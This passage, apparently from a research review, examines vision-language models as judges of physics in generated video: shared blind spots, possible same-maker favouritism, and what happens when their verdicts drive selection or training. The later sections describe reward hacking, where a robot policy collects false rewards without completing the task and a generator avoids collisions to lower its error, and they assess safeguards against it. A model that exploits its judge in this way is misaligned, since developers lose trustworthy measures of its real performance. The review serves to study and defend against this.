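Waving cloth fits a shared weakness, since it was the hardest scene for the generators and the judge's ranking was no use there. The dropped ball and the moving shadow do not fit. Across all twelve scenes, the correlation between the generators' average error and the judge's agreement with people is about −0.2. A shared weakness would make this correlation negative, but with only twelve scenes, a value this small could easily be chance. The wide range within each scene also counts against the idea that training on video gives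 all generators the same blind spots.

Averaging the published scores by topic gives errors of 42% for shadows, 48% for fluids, 52% for rigid objects and 56% for cloth. Yuan and colleagues attribute the better results on optics to the abundance of still images in training data, which supports the premise that models learn appearance more easily than dynamics. Cloth has the highest average error, although they call fluids the hardest area. Generators' physical preferences had little correlation with visual quality, at −0.05 for aesthetic quality and 0.15 for smoothness of motion.

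A generator that fails this test for a particular error does not necessarily make that error in its own videos. The ranking of generators by error agreed with the ranking from human ratings on roughly 72% of pairs of generators (τ = 0.44). The method also needs access to the generator's noise predictions, so outsiders cannot apply it to closed systems such as Veo. Larger generators and those that handle more frames generally did better, so the generators' weaknesses may shrink.

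The clips contain usable evidence. The image encoders that Internò and colleagues tested did far better on these pairs than the best generator, which judged only 56% of them correctly. Training a model on images without teaching it physics does not by itself prevent it from telling the clips apart.

Generators and judges also score near chance on IntPhys 2. NVIDIA's Cosmos, a video generator, scored 49.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.6%. These similar scores don't show that the models fail on the same clips. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 22% of clips. Shared blind spots would raise that figure, to at most about 44%. Measuring the overlap requires both models' answers to each clip, not just their average scores.

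### Egocentric video

The best evidence for a shared weakness comes from *Physion-Eval*. Generators and VLMs did worse on egocentric video, but untrained viewers did better, so the flaws in those clips were not simply harder to see. Experts also rated these flaws as slightly more severe, averaging 3.32 out of 5 compared with 3.10 in other clips.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that generators struggle because they have seen little egocentric video and because a head-mounted camera moves so much. Both problems could affect judges too, since the VLM encoders that Sethuraman and colleagues probed captured little information about camera movement.

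The averages make the overlap look more general than it is. Kling 2.5, Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 Fast had flaws in far more of their egocentric clips than their exocentric ones, but Hailuo 2.3 did about equally badly from both viewpoints, and Wan 2.2 did better on egocentric video. The egocentric clips also all showed kitchen work, while the exocentric ones covered 17 kinds of physical process, including melting and reflection. To isolate the effect of viewpoint, researchers would need to film the same events from both.

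Judges seem to have trouble with egocentric video whether or not a generator produced the errors. The judge in *Ego2Act* also missed most of the cuts that researchers had made in real first-person recordings. This suggests a general difficulty with detecting brief changes in such footage, at least for that judge and its way of sampling frames.

### Events that are hard for everyone

Generators and judges may do badly on the same kind of event just because it is difficult. For example, a generator may struggle to keep a small object consistent against a crowded background, and anyone would find it hard to notice if the object disappeared. A shared weakness is more interesting if judges miss errors that people can see, which can be checked by comparing judges' detection rates with those of people.

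For each error type in *SPOTLIGHT*, the table shows the percentage of errors that people and each of the two judges fully matched. The last two columns show each judge's rate divided by the human rate.

| Error type | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemini relative to people | Qwen relative to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt not followed | 45.0% | 20.8% | 21.4% | 46% | 48% |
| Physics | 33.9% | 14.4% | 20.3% | 42% | 60% |
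| Motion | 30.0% | 11.1% | 13.0% | 37% | 43% |
| Logic | 21.4% | 5.9% | 11.4% | 28% | 53% |
| Anatomy | 17.6% | 8.3% | 7.0% | 47% | 40% |
| Appearing or disappearing | 12.1% | 9.0% | 1.5% | 74% | 12% |

Relative to people, Gemini did best on things that appear or disappear, while Qwen did worst in that category, although the raw rates alone could make it look like a blind spot for both judges. Gemini fell furthest short of people on logical errors, such as a person holding two poses at once, but Qwen had no such problem. The two judges therefore need different kinds of help, which an average over "VLMs" would hide.

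The relative figures are rough because the human rates come from only 80 clips, with few errors of each type. The method also cannot detect blind spots that people share with generators and judges, because an error that people overlook never enters the reference list. Simulated violations avoid this problem because the researchers know exactly what they changed.

### How much judges differ from one another

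If training on video gave every VLM the same blind spots, judges should resemble one another. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick* using JudgeFit, a method that builds a separate list of error types for each judge. The judge first describes the physical errors it finds in 200 generated videos, and a language model groups the descriptions into categories. The judge then scores each video in each category. The language model compares these scores with human ratings and drops, merges, splits, adds or rewords categories, keeping a change only if it improves the match.

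The researchers applied this to 16 VLMs from eight families and tested the results on another 100 videos. The judges' average rank correlation with people was 0.24 with a fixed list of four areas of physics and 0.32 with their own lists. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, reached 0.48, and the weakest, GLM-4.6V, reached 0.14.

Momentum, trajectory and rigidity each appeared in 15 of the judges' 16 lists, and gravity in 14. Impenetrability (solidity) and deformation each appeared in only five, and buoyancy and surface tension in two. Cao and colleagues argue that a VLM cannot reliably detect concepts it never raises. But the judges may also have left out buoyancy because few of the 200 videos showed anything floating.

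Naming a concept doesn't prove that a judge can assess it well either. GLM-4.6V with extended reasoning covered 18 concepts, as many as the best judge, but its correlation with people was only 0.16. A judge can also sometimes score concepts it doesn't name on its own. Reka Edge's correlation rose from 0.04 with the list built from its own descriptions to 0.15 after the language model revised that list. Some apparent blind spots may therefore be concepts that nobody asked the judge to check. Gemini 2.5 Pro grouped and edited the categories for all 16 judges, so their lists may also look more alike than the judges are.

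Judges can disagree about whether a problem exists. In *WORLDJEN*, Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer the same questions about the same frames from six generators. On object permanence, Gemini's average scores ranged from 3.4 to 4.3 out of 5, while Claude's ranged from 2.7 to 2.9. The two also ranked the generators differently on object permanence, with a rank correlation of 0.37, compared with 0.89 on physical mechanics.

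That closer agreement may partly reflect which frames the judges saw. For physical mechanics, both received about a dozen frames from roughly the first two seconds of each clip. Neither could detect an impossible event later in the clip, so the sampling gave both a blind spot unrelated to their training.

### Judges and generators from the same maker

Language models can favour their own output when they grade text, according to two 2024 studies cited by Cao and colleagues, one by Arjun Panickssery and colleagues and the other by Koki Wataoka and colleagues. The finding does not carry over directly to video. A language model grading its own text reads sentences it would have been likely to write, but Gemini does not generate Veo's clips. If Gemini favoured those clips, there would have to be another cause, such as overlap in the two models' training footage or captions that one model wrote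 for the other's training.

None of the studies described so far was designed to test for this preference in video, but some include judges and generators from the same maker. *WORLDJEN* is one of the more informative studies because two judges from different companies scored the same clips. The table gives their average scores for physical mechanics on 20 prompts.

| Generator | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Difference |
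|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 3.40 | 2.69 | 0.71 |
| Wan 2.2 A14B | 3.10 | 2.58 | 0.52 |
| Kling 2.6 Pro | 2.83 | 2.55 | 0.28 |
| LTX-2 | 2.91 | 2.64 | 0.27 |
| Wan 2.1 1.3B | 2.82 | 2.58 | 0.24 |
| Hunyuan 1.5 | 2.45 | 2.35 | 0.10 |

Gemini scored every generator higher than Claude did, and the gap was largest for Google's Veo. Gemini also spread its scores more widely, which would make the gap largest for the best generator even without a bias toward Google's model, and both judges ranked Veo first. A straight line fitted to the two judges' scores for the other five generators predicts a Gemini score of about 3.1 for Veo. The actual score was about 0.3 points higher, but 20 clips and a line through five points are too little evidence to establish a bias.

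Other comparisons from the study give no sign that Gemini favored Veo. Averaged over all 16 qualities, Gemini scored Veo 1.03 points higher than Claude did and Kling 1.00 points higher. In ratings based on head-to-head wins, Claude put Veo 82 points ahead of Kling, and Gemini put it 68 points ahead. Seven people who compared the clips without knowing which generator had made them also preferred Veo overall, though they were not judging physics alone.

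In *SPOTLIGHT*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the fewest errors in clips from Veo 3, also a Google model. But human annotators also found the fewest there, marking 507 errors for Veo, 517 for Seedance and 580 for LTX-2. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, when asked about each error type separately, found the fewest in clips from ByteDance's Seedance.

Zhang and colleagues tested some VLMs on clips from the same company's generator, including Gemini on Google's Veo, GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's Sora 2 and Qwen3-VL on Alibaba's Wan 2.2, but they used the results to compare VLMs with people. On Veo's egocentric clips, J was between 3.7% and 5.6% for Gemini 3.0 Pro, depending on the frame rate, and between 1.5% and 2.6% for GPT-5.2, depending on the number of frames. Both judges were close to useless, but Gemini was no worse than GPT-5.2 at detecting flaws in Google's clips. The study also included NVIDIA's Cosmos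 Reason judges but no NVIDIA generator, so it doesn't show how those judges would treat clips from Cosmos-Predict.

### An experiment that could decide it

A test for favouritism needs judges and generators from at least two makers. Every judge scores clips from every generator, and people rate the same clips. The numbers in this invented example are average scores for physical plausibility.

| | Veo clips | Wan clips | Veo's lead |
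|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.5 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Gemini | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.4 |

All three score Veo higher, so the rankings can't show whether the judges are biased. But Gemini overstates Veo's lead by 0.4 points and Qwen understates it by 0.2, so each judge's error benefits its own maker's generator. The same pattern could arise if Gemini spreads its scores over a wider range and Qwen over a narrower one. Adding Sora with a GPT judge and Cosmos-Predict with a Cosmos Reason judge would help separate the two explanations, because a difference in range should affect good generators regardless of who made them.

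Miss rates are a better test for shared blind spots than scores because they concern specific errors. Experts would first mark the errors in each clip, and researchers would then compare miss rates only on errors of similar type, severity and duration. They would also need real clips to measure false alarms, because a judge that rarely flags anything from one generator will have a high miss rate there however well it understands physics.

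If judges miss about 80% of errors, the experiment would need about 500 flawed clips for each combination of judge and generator to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point same-maker effect at the usual 5% significance level. Fewer would be enough if every judge saw the same clips. Each viewer comparison in *Physion-Eval* used 100 flawed clips across both viewpoints. With that many per generator, the experiment would probably detect only effects of about 22 points or more.

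Researchers could then test whether a judge responds to the look of a generator's video or shares the generator's errors about physics. Many generators work on compressed video, using an autoencoder to compress and restore the frames. Passing staged impossible clips through Wan's autoencoder would give them some of the fine texture of Wan's output without changing the events. If Qwen then accepted the clips more often while other judges did not, the look alone would be affecting its verdict. If the autoencoder made no difference, but Qwen still missed more of Wan's own errors than other judges did, a shared weakness in physics would be the more likely cause. The test requires a public autoencoder, so outside researchers could run it on Wan but not on Veo.

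## Using the judge's verdict for training or selection

A judge that makes few mistakes on a test set can cause far more trouble when its verdicts decide which clips are kept. Selection discards the flawed clips that the judge catches and keeps the ones it wrongly passes, so its mistakes become more common among the clips that remain. Training makes this worse because the generator or robot policy learns to produce more of whatever the judge rewards, including flaws the judge misses, which researchers call reward hacking.

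### When more candidates make the choice worse

In best-of-N selection, a generator makes N clips from the same prompt and the judge keeps the one with the highest score. As an invented example, suppose 20% of a generator's clips are physically consistent and the judge gives each of them 4 out of 5. Of the flawed clips, it mistakenly gives 2.5% a score of 5 and the rest a 2. Those mistakes make up 2% of all clips, so with a pass mark of 3 the judge classifies 98% of clips correctly.

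| Candidates | Average score of the chosen clip | Chosen clip is sound | Chosen clip fooled the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.46 | 20% | 2% |
| 5 | 3.52 | 62% | 10% |
| 10 | 4.02 | 73% | 18% |
| 50 | 4.64 | 36% | 64% |
| 100 | 4.87 | 13% | 87% |

The judge picks a sound clip when the N candidates include at least one sound clip and none that fools it. The probability of this is 0.98ᴺ − 0.78ᴺ, which peaks at about 11 candidates and then falls, while the average score keeps rising. A developer who watched only the score would think 100 candidates worked best.

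The decline happens because the clips that fool the judge score higher than the sound ones. If both kinds scored 4 and the judge chose at random among tied clips, the share of sound choices would climb towards 91% and stay there.

Selection helped in a real test, where success rose as the number of candidates increased to ten. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* used Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose among imagined rollouts of simulated kitchen tasks, then used the simulator to check whether the chosen actions worked. The world model tended to show more success than the simulator did, so the prompt included warnings about objects that move when the gripper is merely near them, keep moving after it lets go, or jump to the goal. Gemini also had to state what caused the movement before judging success. It is unclear how much these instructions helped, and ten candidates may be too few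 to reveal a decline in success.

A score can also favour a harmless-looking shortcut, as when WMReward and GEOPHYS selected clips with little movement.

### A reward that rose while the robot failed

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (June 2026), Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a nut and place it on a peg, using a VLM's verdicts as the only reward. At every step, Qwen3-VL-8B received five frames of the attempt so far and answered 1 if it judged the task complete or 0 if not. Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose, but the robot never completed the task.

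The false rewards came from the judge classifying the task as successful too early, often while the robot was still picking up the nut. The policy could therefore collect rewards without reaching the peg.

The researchers cut three successful demonstrations into clips ending at each successive step. The judge rewarded only 5.3% of the clips that ended before the task was complete, but it rewarded just 0.6% of those that showed the finished task, so it was about nine times as likely to reward an unfinished attempt as a finished one. At 5.3% per step, a 100-step attempt would contain about five false rewards even before the policy learned to produce more of them.

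The proposed repair, Demo2Reward, changes the instruction and leaves the judge's weights alone. A second VLM sees a demonstration and examples of the judge's mistakes, then rewrites the instruction. The program keeps the new version if it improves

score = share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips rewarded

The small weight on the second term makes it more important to avoid false rewards, which teach the wrong behaviour, than missed successes, which slow learning. The original instruction for the nut task was to pick up a nut and place it onto a peg. The revised instruction required the final frame to show the grey nut fully seated on the red peg, with no visible gap.

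| Task | Unfinished clips rewarded, before and after | Finished clips rewarded, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Nut on peg | 5.3%, 0% | 0.6%, 14.9% |
| Can in container | 26.1%, 0% | 100%, 68.8% |
| Pulling a box with a stick | 0%, 0% | 0%, 41.3% |
| Square nut on square peg | 1.4%, 0% | 33.3%, 6.7% |

The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because the program chose each instruction using the same clips. Successful demonstrations also leave out most of the strange failures that a policy produces while learning. Some instructions fit the judge's quirks rather than the task. One described a blue stick as red, and another counted a box as closed only if the robot had also lifted it off the table.

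The trained policies provide a better test. In further simulated tasks, where the judge gave one reward at the end of each attempt, Demo2Reward raised success by up to 40% compared with the original instruction. On a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot, it led by 20% after about 100 attempts and matched a policy trained with a hand-written success test. The researchers measured success from the simulator's records or the arm's position, so a policy could not improve these results by getting the VLM to accept failed attempts.

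Replacing the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL judge with the 32-billion-parameter version did not substantially improve the policy in two simulated tasks, and sometimes made it worse.

### Three voting judges

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations*, reported gains from VLM rewards without clear signs of exploitation. They trained text-only language models to write programs that draw physical events, such as a ball rolling off a ramp. Each scene came with 4 to 12 questions about what the animation should show. Three VLMs, Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and GLM-4.6V, viewed the animation and voted on each answer. A program earned a reward only if it ran and every answer was yes.

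Voting helps if the judges make different mistakes. If three judges each wrongly pass 10% of flawed clips independently, a majority vote will pass only 2.8% of them. If they all miss the same clips, the figure stays at 10%. Blind spots that the judges share could therefore still be exploited.

A fourth VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored the results. It passed 4.4% of a 7-billion-parameter model's programs before reward training and 11.1% after. This check is useful because the model had not trained against that judge, but Qwen2.5-VL comes from the same family as one of the training judges.

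People also audited the animations. They agreed with the VLM on 88.2% of the 7-billion-parameter model's results before reward training and 88.7% afterwards, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that the model really improved. But most of the animations were failures, so overall agreement could be high even if many of the judge's passes were wrong. After training, the judge passed 11.1% of the programs, and people disagreed with it on 11.3% of the results. If both figures cover the same programs, people could have disagreed with every pass. That is unlikely, but the share of passed animations that people also passed would be much stronger evidence.

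The researchers also tried a language model that judged the code without seeing the animation. During training it gave rewards at least as high as the VLMs did, but the resulting programs performed worse. It could reward code that looked right but drew the wrong event or did not run.

### World-Gymnast and real-robot trials

A policy trained in a robot world model has two things to exploit, the judge and the world model's physics. Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, took this risk and then tested the policy on real robots. The policy made eight attempts at each task inside a world model, and GPT-4o marked each attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure. The training method compared each mark, r, with the group's average, μ, and standard deviation, σ:

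A = (r − μ) / σ

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its A is positive and less likely if its A is negative. If all eight attempts get the same mark, the method discards the group.

False passes can therefore dominate the training signal on hard tasks. Suppose all eight attempts fail but GPT-4o passes one. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.354, so the false pass gets A = 2.47 and each of the others gets −0.35. If the false-pass rate were 5%, an invented figure, about a third of such groups would contain at least one false pass. The rest would provide no signal, so nearly everything the policy learned from these groups would come from the judge's errors.

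The real-robot results show that such errors did not prevent useful learning. Each figure comes from 50 trials. "Imitating chosen rollouts" means that a VLM selected successful rollouts and the policy learned to copy both these and real demonstrations.

| Real-robot success | Before reward training | Imitating chosen rollouts | World-Gymnast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 30% | 58% |
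| Close the drawer | 62% | 60% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the blue sink | 4% | 10% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the yellow basket | 8% | 17% | 78% |

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the world model's errors and the VLM's false verdicts harmed imitation more. World-Gymnast relied on similar verdicts, however, so false verdicts cannot be the whole explanation. World-Gymnast also learned from failed attempts, which imitation discarded.

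The trials measure the combined result but do not show how often GPT-4o was wrong. Its prompt included a note that the generated video might contain artifacts, which could encourage it to overlook physical violations. The researchers warn that VLM hallucinations can harm training and that policies may exploit the world model's false physics.

### Flattening the judge's scores

The best-of-N example suggests another defence, stopping the judge from giving a few passing clips exceptionally high scores. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) builds this into a judge's training. Annotators marked individual clips as pass or fail for physical plausibility and deformed subjects. The usual training method pairs a passing clip with a failing one and widens the difference between their scores, Δ. It doesn't limit score differences between passing clips, so the judge may give the highest scores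 to clips with some irrelevant feature, which a generator will learn to produce.

SoliReward adds pairs in which both clips passed, with the loss

L = −½ log σ(Δ) − ½ log σ(−Δ)

where σ is now the function that turns a score difference into a probability. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. Training therefore pulls the scores of passing clips together.

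Adding the pairs hardly changed the judge's accuracy, which was 77.6% with the usual method and 78.3% with the added pairs. But when the researchers used each judge to train the generator HunyuanVideo, its score on a separate automatic test of how well videos depict people rose from 0.843 to 0.869 with the usual judge and to 0.900 with the judge that had the added pairs. Judges with nearly the same accuracy can therefore differ substantially in how much they improve a generator when used as rewards.

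Flattening the judge's scores too much can also hurt training. Adding a term that trained the judge to sort clips into pass and fail barely changed its accuracy, but it narrowed the gap between the scores of good and bad clips by about 20%, and the generator improved less. The score has to separate sound clips from flawed ones without exaggerating differences among the sound ones. These comparisons rely on other automatic judges, so they are weaker evidence against exploitation of the judge than a human audit would be.

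### Rewards from answers and rewards from motion

In *PhyCo*, Narayanan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator to follow stated values for friction, bounciness, softness and applied force. Their judge was a small Qwen2.5-VL model, which they first trained on simulated clips until it answered about 85% of physics questions correctly. For force, they drew a blue wedge on the video and asked the judge whether the object moved within it. The reward increased with the judge's preference for the correct answer over the wrong one.

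The training program also calculated how changes to the generated video would affect that preference and adjusted the generator accordingly. This gives more detailed feedback than a single score. In principle, the generator could also learn to make small visual changes that improve the judge's verdict without improving the motion.

PhysicsIQ, which compares generated movement with real recordings, provides an independent check. Training with the judge raised the score from 38.9 to 43.6 on clips of the length used in training, but only from 35.3 to 36.3 on longer ones. The average error in force direction also fell, from 38° to 23°, but this result is less independent because another trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B measured the error. Viewers strongly preferred PhyCo's clips to those of most other generators, but they rated the version without the VLM reward, so their preference is not evidence of whether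 the reward helped.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *PhysRVG*, avoided a VLM's opinion altogether. Their generator continued real videos of solid objects that roll, fall, swing or collide. Software tracked each object's centre in the generated and real versions, and the reward was the negative of the average distance between the two:

R = −(1/NT) Σ |p_real − p_generated|

Here p is an object's position in a frame, and the sum covers N objects and T frames. A generator cannot raise this reward by making a video look realistic if the objects are in the wrong place.

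The generator learned another shortcut, favouring simple straight-line motion and avoiding collisions. A collision takes up very few frames, so the average gives it little weight. Zhang and colleagues responded by detecting sudden changes in acceleration in the tracked motion and giving extra weight to errors around those moments. The best setting gave the collision frame a weight of 3, the frames just before and after it a weight of 2 each, and all others a weight of 1. In a 60-frame clip with one collision, this would raise those three frames' share of the total weight from 5% to 11%.

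In the researchers' examples, the change restored plausible collisions, but the average distance on their test set fell only from 15.41 to 15.03. The measurement that the generator had exploited barely reflected the problem, and people had to look at the clips to see it.

The two kinds of reward also suit different jobs. PhysRVG needs a real recording of each event and rigid objects marked by hand in the first frame. PhyCo's questions can cover a deforming cushion, which a single moving point would describe poorly, but the reward is only as accurate as the judge's answers.

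### Which safeguards the experiments support

The best-supported safeguard is to check the outcome without using the judge. The simulator's records exposed the failure on the nut task, and real-robot trials confirmed most of World-Gymnast's gains. But real trials can be dangerous if the policy has learned something harmful. Sharma and colleagues first ran their policies in the world model to check that they were safe to test. A policy that exploits the world model's false physics could pass that screening, so the first real trials would still need limits on speed and force.

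A held-out judge takes little enough compute to run throughout training. If the training judge's score keeps rising while the held-out judge's score stalls or falls, the developer has a reason to stop and inspect the clips. But none of these experiments shows a held-out judge catching an exploit, and it will miss any error it shares with the training judge. A judge from a different model family is therefore a better choice than an older version of the training judge.

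Human audits are most useful when they focus on clips the judge passes, especially the highest-scoring ones. If people rejected 10 of 100 passed clips before training and 30 of 100 afterwards, the increase would be too large to attribute to chance. Overall agreement between the judge and people could stay high despite this increase, because most clips may still be obvious failures.

Measured quantities are useful alongside a VLM because the two can fail in different ways. A developer could accept a clip of a grasp only if it passes the VLM's check and tracking software shows that the cup started moving only after contact. People would still need to watch some of the clips that pass both checks, as PhysRVG's missing collisions show.
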